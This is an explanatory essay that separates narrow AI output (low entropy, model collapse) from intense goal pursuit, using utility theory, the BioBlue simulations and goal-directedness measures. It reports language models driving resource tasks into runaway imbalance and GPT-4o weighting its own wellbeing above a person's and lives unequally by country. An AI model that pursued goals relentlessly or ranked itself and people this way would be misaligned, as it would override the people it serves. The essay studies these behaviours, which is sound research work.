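# Low output entropy and intense goal pursuit as two senses of extreme AI values

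## Two things people mean by extreme AI values

When people call an AI system's values extreme, they usually mean either that its behaviour has become so narrow that it does nearly the same thing every time, or that it pursues one goal so hard that it gives up almost everything else. Both worries come up, often in the same words, in discussions of language models that learn from the output of earlier language models, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

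Narrow behaviour is the more familiar of the two. A chatbot asked for a metaphor about time will probably answer that time is a river, and in the extreme case an assistant would give the same answer every time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request, and scored how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. That somewhat overstates the sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs pass 0.8 even when they express different ideas, because answers to one request share a topic and a format. But they don't dispute that answers are concentrated, and a river appears in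 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models.

An experiment in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) illustrates the relentless kind of extreme values. It put language models in charge of simple resource simulations. In one task, the model had ten units to divide between two stocks, A and B, at each of 100 steps. The reward for adding to a stock shrank as that stock grew, and a penalty grew with the gap between them, so the sensible policy was to keep the two level. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model now long superseded, began with fairly even splits. From step 11 on, it put all ten units into A at every step. By the end, A had reached 1,076 and B was still at 154.

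### Where the probabilities come from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Time is a", the model might give "river" 80%, "thief" 5% and thousands of other tokens the rest. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn. The output distribution is the set of probabilities for everything the model might say or do in a given situation.

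During training, developers run existing text through the model and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) describes the aim as approximating the distribution of the next token given everything before it. The model therefore learns frequencies as well as facts. If 80 texts in 100 continue with "river", the best prediction gives "river" a probability of 80%, and a model that outputs "river" every time has learned the frequencies badly.

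The text used in this procedure doesn't have to be written by humans. Developers can sample a large batch of answers from one model, train the next model on them, alone or mixed with human text, and then repeat the process with the new model. Each round is a generation. Researchers call the sampled text synthetic data, and the next model learns its frequencies just as it would learn those of human writing, including any gaps.

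### Output entropy

To say how narrow a model's output is, one needs a number for how spread out the output distribution is. The usual choice is entropy, from information theory:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$, and entropy is measured in bits. Each output contributes its surprise, $-\log_2 p_i$, weighted by its probability. Four equally likely outputs each have a surprise of 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the probabilities are instead 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the common output has very little surprise and contributes about 0.04 bits. Each rare output has a surprise of about 6.6 bits but contributes only about 0.07 bits because it comes up so seldom. The total is about 0.24 bits, most of it from the three rare outputs, and without them the entropy would be zero.

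Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options: 4 in the even case, about 1.2 in the lopsided one. Schaeffer and colleagues report this number for the things their 750 metaphors compare time to, and it depends heavily on what counts as an output. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, it is 1.86, or roughly 0.9 bits. Over all the comparisons in all the responses, it is 6.23, or about 2.6 bits, largely because some models listed several metaphors. Both figures pool 15 models, so neither is the entropy of any one model.

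This is a general problem, because entropy can be measured over wording, meaning, actions or final outcomes. "Time is a river" and "time flows like a river" are two wordings of the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way to measure entropy over meanings. The method samples many answers, groups those that imply each other, adds up the probability within each group, and computes the entropy over the groups.

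Variety can rise at one level and fall at another. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a text predictor follow requests, and found more varied vocabulary afterwards but less varied sentence structure and meaning. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found nearly the reverse in programming tasks, where training on people's preferences reduced variety in vocabulary and structure but increased the variety of meaning among usable outputs. That increase came from having many more usable outputs, which contained more duplication than those produced after plain fine-tuning on examples.

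A model's outputs can also end the same way even when their wording varies. A LessWrong post, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, compared the next-token entropy of several OpenAI models, mostly on requests for a random number, and found no consistent drop after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, training on people's ratings). A commenter objected that token-by-token entropy could miss the effect altogether, and gave an anecdote about an OpenAI model that researchers had trained too hard to write positive text, until every story it wrote ended in a wedding party. The model's word choices along the way may have varied as much as any other model's. Similarly, a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent has many good moves available, and nearly all of them lead to a win. Another forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes something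 like this in conversation: two copies of a model, told to talk about anything, drift over 30 turns towards subjects typical of that model, such as engineering for GPT 5.2.

A claim that a model has low entropy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level. From here on, "narrow output" means low entropy at the level under discussion.

### Utility functions and exchange rates

None of these numbers measures how much a system would give up for anything. To describe that, we need the language of preferences. A utility function scores outcomes, giving higher scores to preferred ones. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) fitted such functions to language models by showing them pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and asking which they would prefer. If the answers are complete (every pair gets an answer) and transitive (a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers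 x to z), then some set of scores will reproduce them.

A ranking fixes only the order of the scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 1,000, though the second set looks like an obsession. The two sets differ in their exchange rate, which is how much of one valued thing an agent will give up for one more unit of another. For example, someone who will trade at most two apples for a pear has an exchange rate of two apples per pear.

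In the run with stocks A and B, the model made a lopsided trade. By the benchmark's own formula, the last ten units it put into A added about 0.9 points of reward, while the same ten units in B would have added about 6.3. By then, the gap between the stocks was reducing the reward by 460 points a step. Intense goal pursuit means systematically making trades like this, giving up large amounts of everything else for small gains in one thing, and not stopping at enough. The failure to stop was even plainer in another run, where GPT-4o mini was supposed to hold two levels near a target of 100 and drove one of them 10,978 above it. How lopsided the trades get depends on the shape of the utility function.

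These runs illustrate intense goal pursuit but don't prove that the model had a relentless goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, one of which is that the model may have been copying itself, because each prompt contained the full history of earlier moves and language models tend to continue patterns. In that case, "ten units to A" was narrow output that happened to look like a goal. The published excerpts are also selected failures, with no failure rate given, and some runs went well throughout.

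People confuse the two senses partly because the same formula can describe both output probabilities and economic choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, the rule that turns its internal scores into probabilities is exactly a standard economic model of choice, in which a person picks the option whose utility plus random noise is highest. Researchers can therefore read the same score as the likelihood of an output or as the utility of an option. This equivalence is useful for estimating preferences, but a 97% chance of picking A over B doesn't by itself give an exchange rate between them. To get one, an experimenter has to vary the amounts on offer and find where the choice flips.

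Exchange rates of this kind vary with the task in which a model makes its choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put paired choices to five models inside different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcomes held up, but the exchange rates between them shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of a model's held-out choices on average, then promised the models either a highly ranked or a low-ranked outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. When the models were simply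 told to try hard, judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time.

### What "tail" refers to

The tail of a distribution is its rare outputs or events. In the 750 time metaphors, the tail consists of 23 comparisons that each appeared fewer than seven times and together account for 45 responses. Tail loss is the disappearance of such rare outputs when models learn from earlier models' outputs. *Position* (2025), a paper that sorts the competing definitions of "model collapse", lists tail loss as one of them, in which models still handle common cases but fail on rare ones.

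Some descriptions of tail loss make it sound like blandness. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), successive models fitted to a bell curve lose the extreme values and move towards the mean, while the spread shrinks towards a single point. In other descriptions, the system moves to an extreme, which is also correct in one respect, even for the blandest model. When an output with a 97% probability becomes the only output, its probability rises to 100% and the others fall to zero. These probabilities are as extreme as possible, even though the content of the output may be average.

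The content of a model's outputs may also become unusual. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a bias too slight to notice in one output can spiral when an AI repeatedly builds on its own work. This happens during use, without any retraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) lists similar effects among the proposed dangers of training on generated text, separately from the loss of tails: the distribution may drift away from the real one, and the generator's quirks may grow. Suppose a model's suggestions for the top rate of income tax are spread around 40%. Tail loss alone would leave it always suggesting 40%, but with drift as well, it might always suggest 95%. Most people would call the 95% model extreme, which is a fair description of its opinion but doesn't tell them what it would sacrifice to bring about such a tax.

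The word "tail" can also mislead because it refers to different distributions in the two cases. In writing about powerful optimisers, it often means the rare outcomes with very high scores. An agent that can bring about any of a million outcomes, and picks the one its utility function scores highest, will by construction produce something that random action would almost never produce. Tail loss, by contrast, is the removal of rare examples from training data. One system could both lose rare sentences from its training text and bring about rare outcomes in the world, so we can't infer from the first whether an optimiser favours rare outcomes.

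Some mechanism would have to link low output entropy to intense goal pursuit. Perhaps the lost examples included the ones that taught a model when to stop. Or, as one argument holds, learners that compress what they know may end up with simple goals that have no limit. The question is whether losing rare data can produce a relentless goal or only uniform output.

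## What makes the pursuit of a goal intense

The size of the number an AI attaches to its goal doesn't by itself determine how intensely the AI pursues it, though people often picture an obsessive AI as one that attaches an enormous number. An agent that scores tea at 2 and coffee at 3 picks coffee, and multiplying both scores by ten doesn't change its choice. The same is true of gambles, because the agent weights each score by its probability and the factor of ten appears on both sides of every comparison.

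How intensely an agent pursues a goal depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between its scores for different outcomes. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three outcomes in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 1,000, but they lead to different choices about gambles. Suppose two agents, one with each set of scores, can either take the middle outcome for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. The first agent gambles only if the best outcome has more than a 50% chance, while the second gambles if that chance is anything above 1 in 999. The second agent will therefore give up a certain outcome for a very small chance at the one it values most, and it would make the same choice if all its scores were ten times larger.

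The scale of an agent's utilities matters if the agent chooses with some random error. If its utilities grow tenfold and the noise stays the same, it picks the better option more often. But that reliability, which the rationality parameter (β) measures, is separate from how much the agent will give up for its goal.

To find out how much it will give up, we have to look at trades. If $U(a, b)$ is the utility of having $a$ units of one good and $b$ of another, the amount of B an agent will give up for a little more A is

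$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\partial U / \partial a}{\partial U / \partial b}$$

The numerator is how much utility a little more A adds, and the denominator is how much a little more B adds. Multiplying $U$ by ten multiplies both by ten, so the ratio doesn't change.

### Dividing ten units between two goods

Suppose an agent has ten units of money to divide between two goods, A and B. It cares slightly more about A, giving it a weight of 1.0 and B a weight of 0.9. How it divides the money also depends on the shape of its utility function. The table shows what the agent ends up with under four shapes, first when both goods cost one unit each and then when the price of A doubles. The cap of 4 in the third row is arbitrary.

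| Kind of utility | Rule | A and B at equal prices | A and B when A costs double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $a + 0.9b$ | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Logarithmic | $\ln a + 0.9 \ln b$ | 5.26 and 4.74 | 2.63 and 4.74 |
| Capped | $\min(a, 4) + 0.9b$ | 4 and 6 | 0 and 10 |
| Absolute priority | more A always wins; B only breaks ties | 10 and 0 | 5 and 0 |

With linear utility, each additional unit of A is worth slightly more to the agent than a unit of B, no matter how much A it already has. The agent therefore never buys B, which economists call a corner solution. This seemingly fanatical neglect of B requires only a slight preference for A. Here, the agent values one unit of A as much as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, units of B.

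The logarithmic function is concave, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The agent buys A until the last bit of A adds as much as the last bit of B, which happens when $1/a = 0.9/b$. Since $a + b = 10$, that gives $a = 10/1.9$, or about 5.26. The exchange rate is now $b/(0.9a)$, so it depends on how much of each good the agent already has. The agent trades at a rate of about 0.12 units of B per unit of A when it has 9 of A and 1 of B, and at a rate of 10 when it has 1 of A and 9 of B. An agent with a moderate utility function can therefore look desperate when it is short of something, as hungry people do.

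An agent is truly fanatical when it gives A absolute priority over B. It will give up any amount of B for any amount of A, however small, and the weight of 0.9 plays no part in its choices. If both goods come in whole units, with at most ten of each, the rule $11a + b$ gives the same behaviour, because one more A always outweighs ten B. If the goods are infinitely divisible, no single scoring function can reproduce this behaviour.

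Each of these agents has exactly one best division of the money at each price and always picks it. Their output entropy is therefore zero in every row, so entropy doesn't distinguish the moderate agent from the fanatic.

### Whether a goal can be satisfied, and how far it reaches

The capped agent stops buying A at four units because a fifth adds nothing to its score. A cap is the simplest way to give a goal a stopping point. A homeostatic goal, such as keeping body temperature or salt at the right level, is stricter because overshooting lowers the score.

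A utility function can have an upper limit that it never reaches, so that more is always better. An example is $1 - 2^{-a}$, where $a$ is the amount of A and the limit is 1. The first unit of A adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and the tenth about 0.001. An agent with this function and nothing else to spend money on will keep buying A forever, for smaller and smaller gains. If it cares about anything else, it will stop fairly soon, so whether this matters depends on what else is in the utility function.

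Capping one goal also doesn't save resources, because the agent puts what is left into its other goals. The capped agent in the table puts its remaining six units into B, and with a million units it would put 999,996 there. An agent will leave resources unused only if all of its goals are capped. Even then, a cap on the amount doesn't limit how certain the agent tries to be that it has reached that amount. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible that it has four units can keep using resources on guards, spares and recounts.

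A goal that covers a wide stretch of time or space can also lead an agent to make large sacrifices, even if its exchange rate is ordinary. An agent that wants four units of A in this room today needs only four units, but one that wants four units in each of a thousand rooms needs 4,000, even with the same cap and exchange rate in every room. Similarly, if an agent values future years as much as this one, an action that adds a hundredth of a unit of A a year for a million years is worth 10,000 units of A, and an ordinary exchange rate then justifies giving up thousands of units of B today.

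### What happens when costs rise

At equal prices, the linear agent and the absolute-priority agent both spend everything on A, so we can't tell them apart. When the price of A doubles, the linear agent buys no A, as it would at any price above 1.11. The absolute-priority agent still spends everything on A and gets five units. At a hundred times the original price, it would get a tenth of a unit and still buy no B.

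The logarithmic agent does something in between. It spends 5.26 units of money on A whatever the price, so it buys less A as the price rises. In a sense it is more persistent than the linear agent, which looked much more extreme at first.

To measure how intensely an agent pursues a goal, someone has to strengthen the deterrents to pursuing it and see when the agent gives up. Watching the agent put everything into that goal isn't enough. For a real AI system, the deterrent might be effort, delay, lost reward, harm to something else it values, or an instruction to stop.

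A goal can have some of these properties without the others. Most people would give up nearly anything for their first two litres of water in a day and almost nothing for the tenth. The exchange rate for those first litres is very high and so is people's persistence in getting them, but this isn't worrying because the goal is easy to satisfy and concerns one body for one day. An agent is worrying if it keeps pursuing its goal as the sacrifices grow and never has enough. How much damage it does then depends largely on the goal's scope.

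### Runaway behaviour in BioBlue

Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed their BioBlue tasks around several of these shapes to test whether language models would respect them. They tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the prompt contained the rules, all the earlier moves with their rewards, and the current state. The model replied with one number, or two if the task had two goals.

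In the sustainability task, the model harvested a stock that regrew faster when more of it was left. Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. From step 34 of one run, GPT-4o mini harvested 2, then 3, then 4, and it was still repeating that cycle at step 100. By then the stock was full, and under the regrowth formula the model could have taken 5 at every step and kept it full.

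In the second task, the model had to keep a single level near a target while random shocks changed it. The model earned one point per unit it consumed, but once the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly did this without trouble.

The third task had two such levels, independent of each other. Both models often began well and then drove one level far above its target. In the run where GPT-4o mini ended nearly 11,000 above the target, at one step near the end it earned 325 points for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the overshoot.

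The last task, with stocks A and B, is close to the two-goods example because the reward for each stock is logarithmic. (The logarithm has base 1.01, which makes every reward about a hundred times larger than a natural logarithm would but doesn't change the best division of the ten units.) Both models tended to put everything into one stock, as a linear agent would. A hint in the prompt that balancing the totals is beneficial helped, but didn't always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, but by step 6 it was giving everything to B, and it continued to do so. B finished at 1,105 and A at 125.

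Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often these failures happened, though they published the raw logs. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, explains that averaging over runs would hide the pattern. Failures start at different steps, successful runs dilute the failed ones, and a run that favours A cancels one that favours B, so the average looks balanced. These are good reasons to look at single runs, but not to leave out a simple count of failures. Without one, the published tables show that the failures are real and dramatic but not how common they are. The post adds that models usually didn't recover once they had flipped.

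### Copying or pursuing

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. One is that the models were copying their own earlier moves, in which case most of this would be irrelevant to goals.

Much in the logs fits copying. In the run with the hint, the first number in each split counted down by one, from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6 and so on to 0 and 10. The run with the 11,000 overshoot is even more suggestive. From step 31, GPT-4o mini's intake of B went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and it had reached 325 by step 99. At one point it took 80, spent a step putting 5 into A, and then took 85. Counting in fives would produce this pattern. An agent trying to consume as much as possible would have asked for a million units at once, since the task put no limit on how much a model could take.

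Copying would also explain the harmless repetitions, which a relentless goal does not explain. In one run Haiku alternated between splits of 5 and 5 and splits of 6 and 4, and finished with only slightly uneven stocks of 659 and 571. In another it answered the two-level task for long stretches using only the numbers 0 and 7. Luck seems to partly determine whether a model gets stuck in a repetition that keeps the stocks roughly even or in one that gives B too little.

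There is also evidence against copying as the full explanation. In another run of the two-level task, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps and then let B climb to more than 230 above its target, taking irregular amounts such as 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6 and 8. These amounts are harder to explain as the continuation of a simple pattern. And if copying were the only cause, the one-level task should have gone wrong too, because its prompt contained the same kind of history. In one version of the abstract, Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesize that copying is the cause and say that why it appears only with several objectives remains an open question.

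Another of their suggestions is to train models with concave utility functions, which would make balance the best policy. Developers may train models on rewards that are added together, such as a score for helpfulness plus a score for harmlessness, and an agent that maximizes a linear sum tends to put everything into one term. This may well be true of training, but it doesn't fit the two-stock task well. The rewards there were already logarithmic, so a model that added them up would still have found that an even split scores best. To put everything into one stock, it must have been adding up units harvested and ignoring the rewards printed next to them.

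My reading of the evidence would be easy to overstate in either direction, so it is worth being clear about what could settle it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that a model could do these tasks without the record of earlier moves, so an experimenter could delete that record halfway through a runaway run, or replace it with a record of balanced moves. The model should then return to sensible behaviour if it was copying its earlier moves, but go straight back to A if it was maximising A. The moves alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both make identical predictions over the last 90 steps of Haiku's all-into-A run. Even a measure like maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how well a utility function predicts behaviour, could therefore give a copying model a high score. Until someone runs the experiment, copying looks like the better explanation of most of the published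 runs, which would make them cases of narrow output.

### Exchange rates that models report

A different approach is to ask models which outcomes they prefer and work out the exchange rates from their answers. This avoids the long list of earlier moves, because each question stands alone. Mazeika and colleagues did this with the paired choices of 23 models, putting each pair in both orders. In the utility functions they fitted, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean. The chance that a model picks one outcome over another then depends on $d$, the gap between the two means, and $s$, the combined spread (the square root of the sum of the two squared spreads):

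$$P(\text{first over second}) = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the standardised gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale of the fitted numbers is again arbitrary.

To get exchange rates, they varied the amounts on offer, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve for each good:

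$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two amounts are equivalent when their curves give the same utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

That exchange rate is lopsided and ugly, but it comes from a logarithmic curve, on which each additional life adds less than the one before. This is the moderate shape in the two-goods example. (Mazeika and colleagues dropped goods that the curve fitted badly, so the shape is partly a result of that filter.) The ten-to-one figure also compares two separate outcomes, and it doesn't show how GPT-4o would divide a budget between them. Suppose the two curves have the same slope $a$ and differ only in $b$. If an agent's utility is the sum of the two curves,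 the $b$ terms don't affect how it divides a fixed number of rescues, and it splits them evenly. The experiment doesn't test whether the curves can be added this way, but if they can, an agent can have a shocking exchange rate without pursuing a goal relentlessly.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested something close to scope. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later, and found that GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a delayed reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A small benefit that arrives every month forever has a finite value today under exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same percentage for each month of delay, but its value has no limit under hyperbolic discounting. An agent that discounted hyperbolically over all future time could therefore justify any sacrifice for a small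 permanent gain. Answers about money over delays of at most five years are weak evidence that GPT-4o is such an agent.

On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows how reliably their answers match the fitted ranking, but it isn't evidence of intensity because it doesn't show what they would give up to save the painting.

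### How stable the exchange rates are

The exchange rates are the least reliable part of these results. When Trhlik and colleagues placed the choices inside writing tasks, the rates changed by a median factor of about two and a half. They didn't test GPT-4o, but a shift of that size would change its rate of ten American lives to about four or about 25. Either rate would still be lopsided, but half the shifts were larger. The answers changed most on harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, the topics that produce the most alarming exchange rates. Asking the question without a writing task isn't a neutral baseline either, because it produced its own pattern of judgements rather than an average of those from the tasks.

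A model can be consistent within each setting and still value things differently from one setting to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, with circular preferences making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. But the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues suggest that instability between settings may not go away as models improve. Changing the task significantly altered the rankings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of their five models, in 33 of 60 tests, compared with 15 of 60 for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

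Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether models' estimates of monetary value add up. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the lamp for the clock. The estimates were inconsistent enough for the researchers to conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. However, the models were estimating what a person would pay, so this is evidence about how models judge value more than about what they themselves prefer.

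A single model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several underlying rankings predict a model's repeated choices better than one does. Averaging across rankings can hide their intensity. If a model gave A absolute priority in half its answers and B absolute priority in the other half, its pooled choices would look like those of an agent that values the two about equally, though no single answer came from a moderate ranking. Averaging the BioBlue runs would have the same effect.

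None of these studies steadily increases what a model must give up for an outcome to see when it stops pursuing it. Zhou and Ackerman come closest by testing effort, and they found that models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly, even when the gaps in fitted utility were larger. The models' essays were no better when winning would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help. The models did take the prize into account, because when winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred their work over work done with no prize only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, so those models may put more effort into what they say they prefer.

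## Why predictable output and intense pursuit do not imply each other

A system's output entropy can be high or low regardless of how intensely it pursues goals. For example, today's chatbots often produce very predictable output with no sign of a goal behind it.

### Predictable output without a goal

Jiang and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, chosen from 26,070 that they had filtered from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. People checked that the 100 requests were open-ended. Cautious sampling settings don't explain the repetition they found. Even when they doubled the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and used a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote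 identical mottos for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Only part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to one request pass the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs that express different ideas. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. It would probably not have this effect if the models were intensely pursuing a goal of writing about rivers.

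One-word answers can be compared without scoring their similarity. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% of those for tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare the two. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that the uniformity generally holds across languages.

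Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answers the models favour. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in ordinary text, but only 4 of 828 vegetable answers were "potato". The top answer in a category had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% expected if the models had picked among their answers in proportion to word frequency. Parikh traced the training of three families of open models and found that the largest shift towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a text predictor on example requests and answers.

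Fortier, Chen and West (2026) conclude in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that fine-tuning mostly reveals and amplifies preferences that a model picked up from its original training text. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on subjects they didn't plan to test. The model learned the format and, for four of the five test subjects, showed a clear favourite comparison that appeared in none of the examples. When they added one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model ignored it and still chose rivers in 48% of its answers. Changing the model's answers took five to seven copies of such an implausible metaphor, but only one copy of a plausible one.

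This predictability looks like habit. A model gives up nothing by saying "oak", and none of these experiments offered it anything for saying "birch". Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years may be happy with tea when the machine breaks, but we can't tell from their past orders.

### The other three combinations

A mouse that wants cheese above everything else will cross an electrified floor for a crumb, neglect water and sleep, and keep dragging cheese home after its nest is full. If only one short route leads to the cheese, the mouse takes it every time. Its output is predictable and its pursuit is intense, as with the agent in the two-goods example that gave A absolute priority.

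Suppose the same mouse wants the cheese as much as before, but is now on an open floor with the cheese ten squares up and ten squares across. There are 184,756 shortest routes. If the mouse picks one at random, the entropy over routes is about 17.5 bits, but the entropy over outcomes is still zero because the mouse always reaches the cheese.

An opponent can force an agent to vary its behaviour. Suppose a mouse has two exits from its nest, and a cat can guard only one. If the mouse uses the left exit with probability $p$ and the cat has learned its habits, the cat guards the more likely exit and catches the mouse with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. The mouse does best at $p = 1/2$, where its choice of exit has the highest entropy. A mouse that cares more about getting out alive has more reason to be unpredictable. Someone who treated only repetitive behaviour as a warning sign would miss this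 kind of intense goal pursuit.

The last combination, varied behaviour without a goal, is the easiest to produce. Examples are a mouse that turns left or right according to a coin toss and a language model sampled at a temperature high enough to make its words nearly random. A milder case is Phi-4, the most unusual model in Parikh's census. No other model gave almost a third of its answers, including "barometer" as a kind of weather. When Parikh had the models always output their most likely token, Phi-4's answers became much more ordinary, so a good part of its originality came from random sampling.

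### Measuring whether behaviour is directed at something

Entropy can't distinguish these mice because it doesn't take the cheese into account. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that does, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much this helps, compared with guessing at random.

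In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which end has the cheese, and it moves left or right. The calculation begins with a hypothesis about the goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The hypothesis must then yield predictions, and it shouldn't assume that the mouse is perfect. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. In the corridor, these behaviours all have the form

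$$P(\text{towards the cheese}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where β is the rationality parameter. At zero the mouse moves at random, and as β grows towards infinity it goes to the cheese every time.

The next step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the formula has to give 0.8, so $e^{2\beta} = 4$ and $\beta = \log 2$, or about 0.69. (The logarithms here are natural ones.) The quality of a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

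$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half and scores $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. MEG is the best prediction's score minus the score for random guessing, which here is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction assigns that direction a probability of 1, so it scores 0 and MEG is 0.69, the maximum for two options.

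A mouse that always turns left is just as deterministic. But it gets the cheese only half the time, and no value of β predicts its moves better than guessing, so its MEG for cheese is zero. The table compares five mice. The second column gives the entropy of each mouse's moves for an observer who can see where the cheese is, and the third for one who can't.

| Mouse | Entropy, cheese visible | Entropy, cheese hidden | MEG for cheese |
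|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.69 |
| Goes to it 80% of the time | 0.72 bits | 1 bit | 0.19 |
| Always turns left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.69 |

An observer who can't see the cheese can't tell a mouse that always goes to it from a mouse that chooses its turns by coin toss, and a mouse that always turns left seems to be the one pursuing a goal single-mindedly. The same could happen with an AI system if its behaviour depends on something its observers haven't recorded.

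In the last row, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because the position of the cheese predicts the behaviour perfectly in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative sign, but they leave it positive for simplicity.

Varying its route to the cheese also doesn't lower a mouse's MEG. Suppose two of four corridors lead to the cheese. One mouse always takes the first good corridor, and another picks between the two at random. The cheese hypothesis gives each good corridor a probability of one half, so it predicts both mice equally well. Both have a MEG of 0.69, although the entropy of their choices is 0 bits for the first mouse and 1 bit for the second.

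### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and 30% of the time wind pushes the agent one extra square towards it. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for every other square.

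The first experiment used agents that normally made the best move, but had them act at random some fraction of the time, from 10% to 90%. MEG for the real reward fell towards zero as the random share rose. The experiment also measured MEG without specifying the goal in advance, using a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts the agent. That score fell too, since no goal predicts random moves.

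The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The agents still behaved optimally, but MEG for the real reward went down, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many ways of acting do well. The score from the search stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares because they had no reason to walk further, so they looked strongly directed at a goal that covered only those squares, which was narrower than the one they had been optimising.

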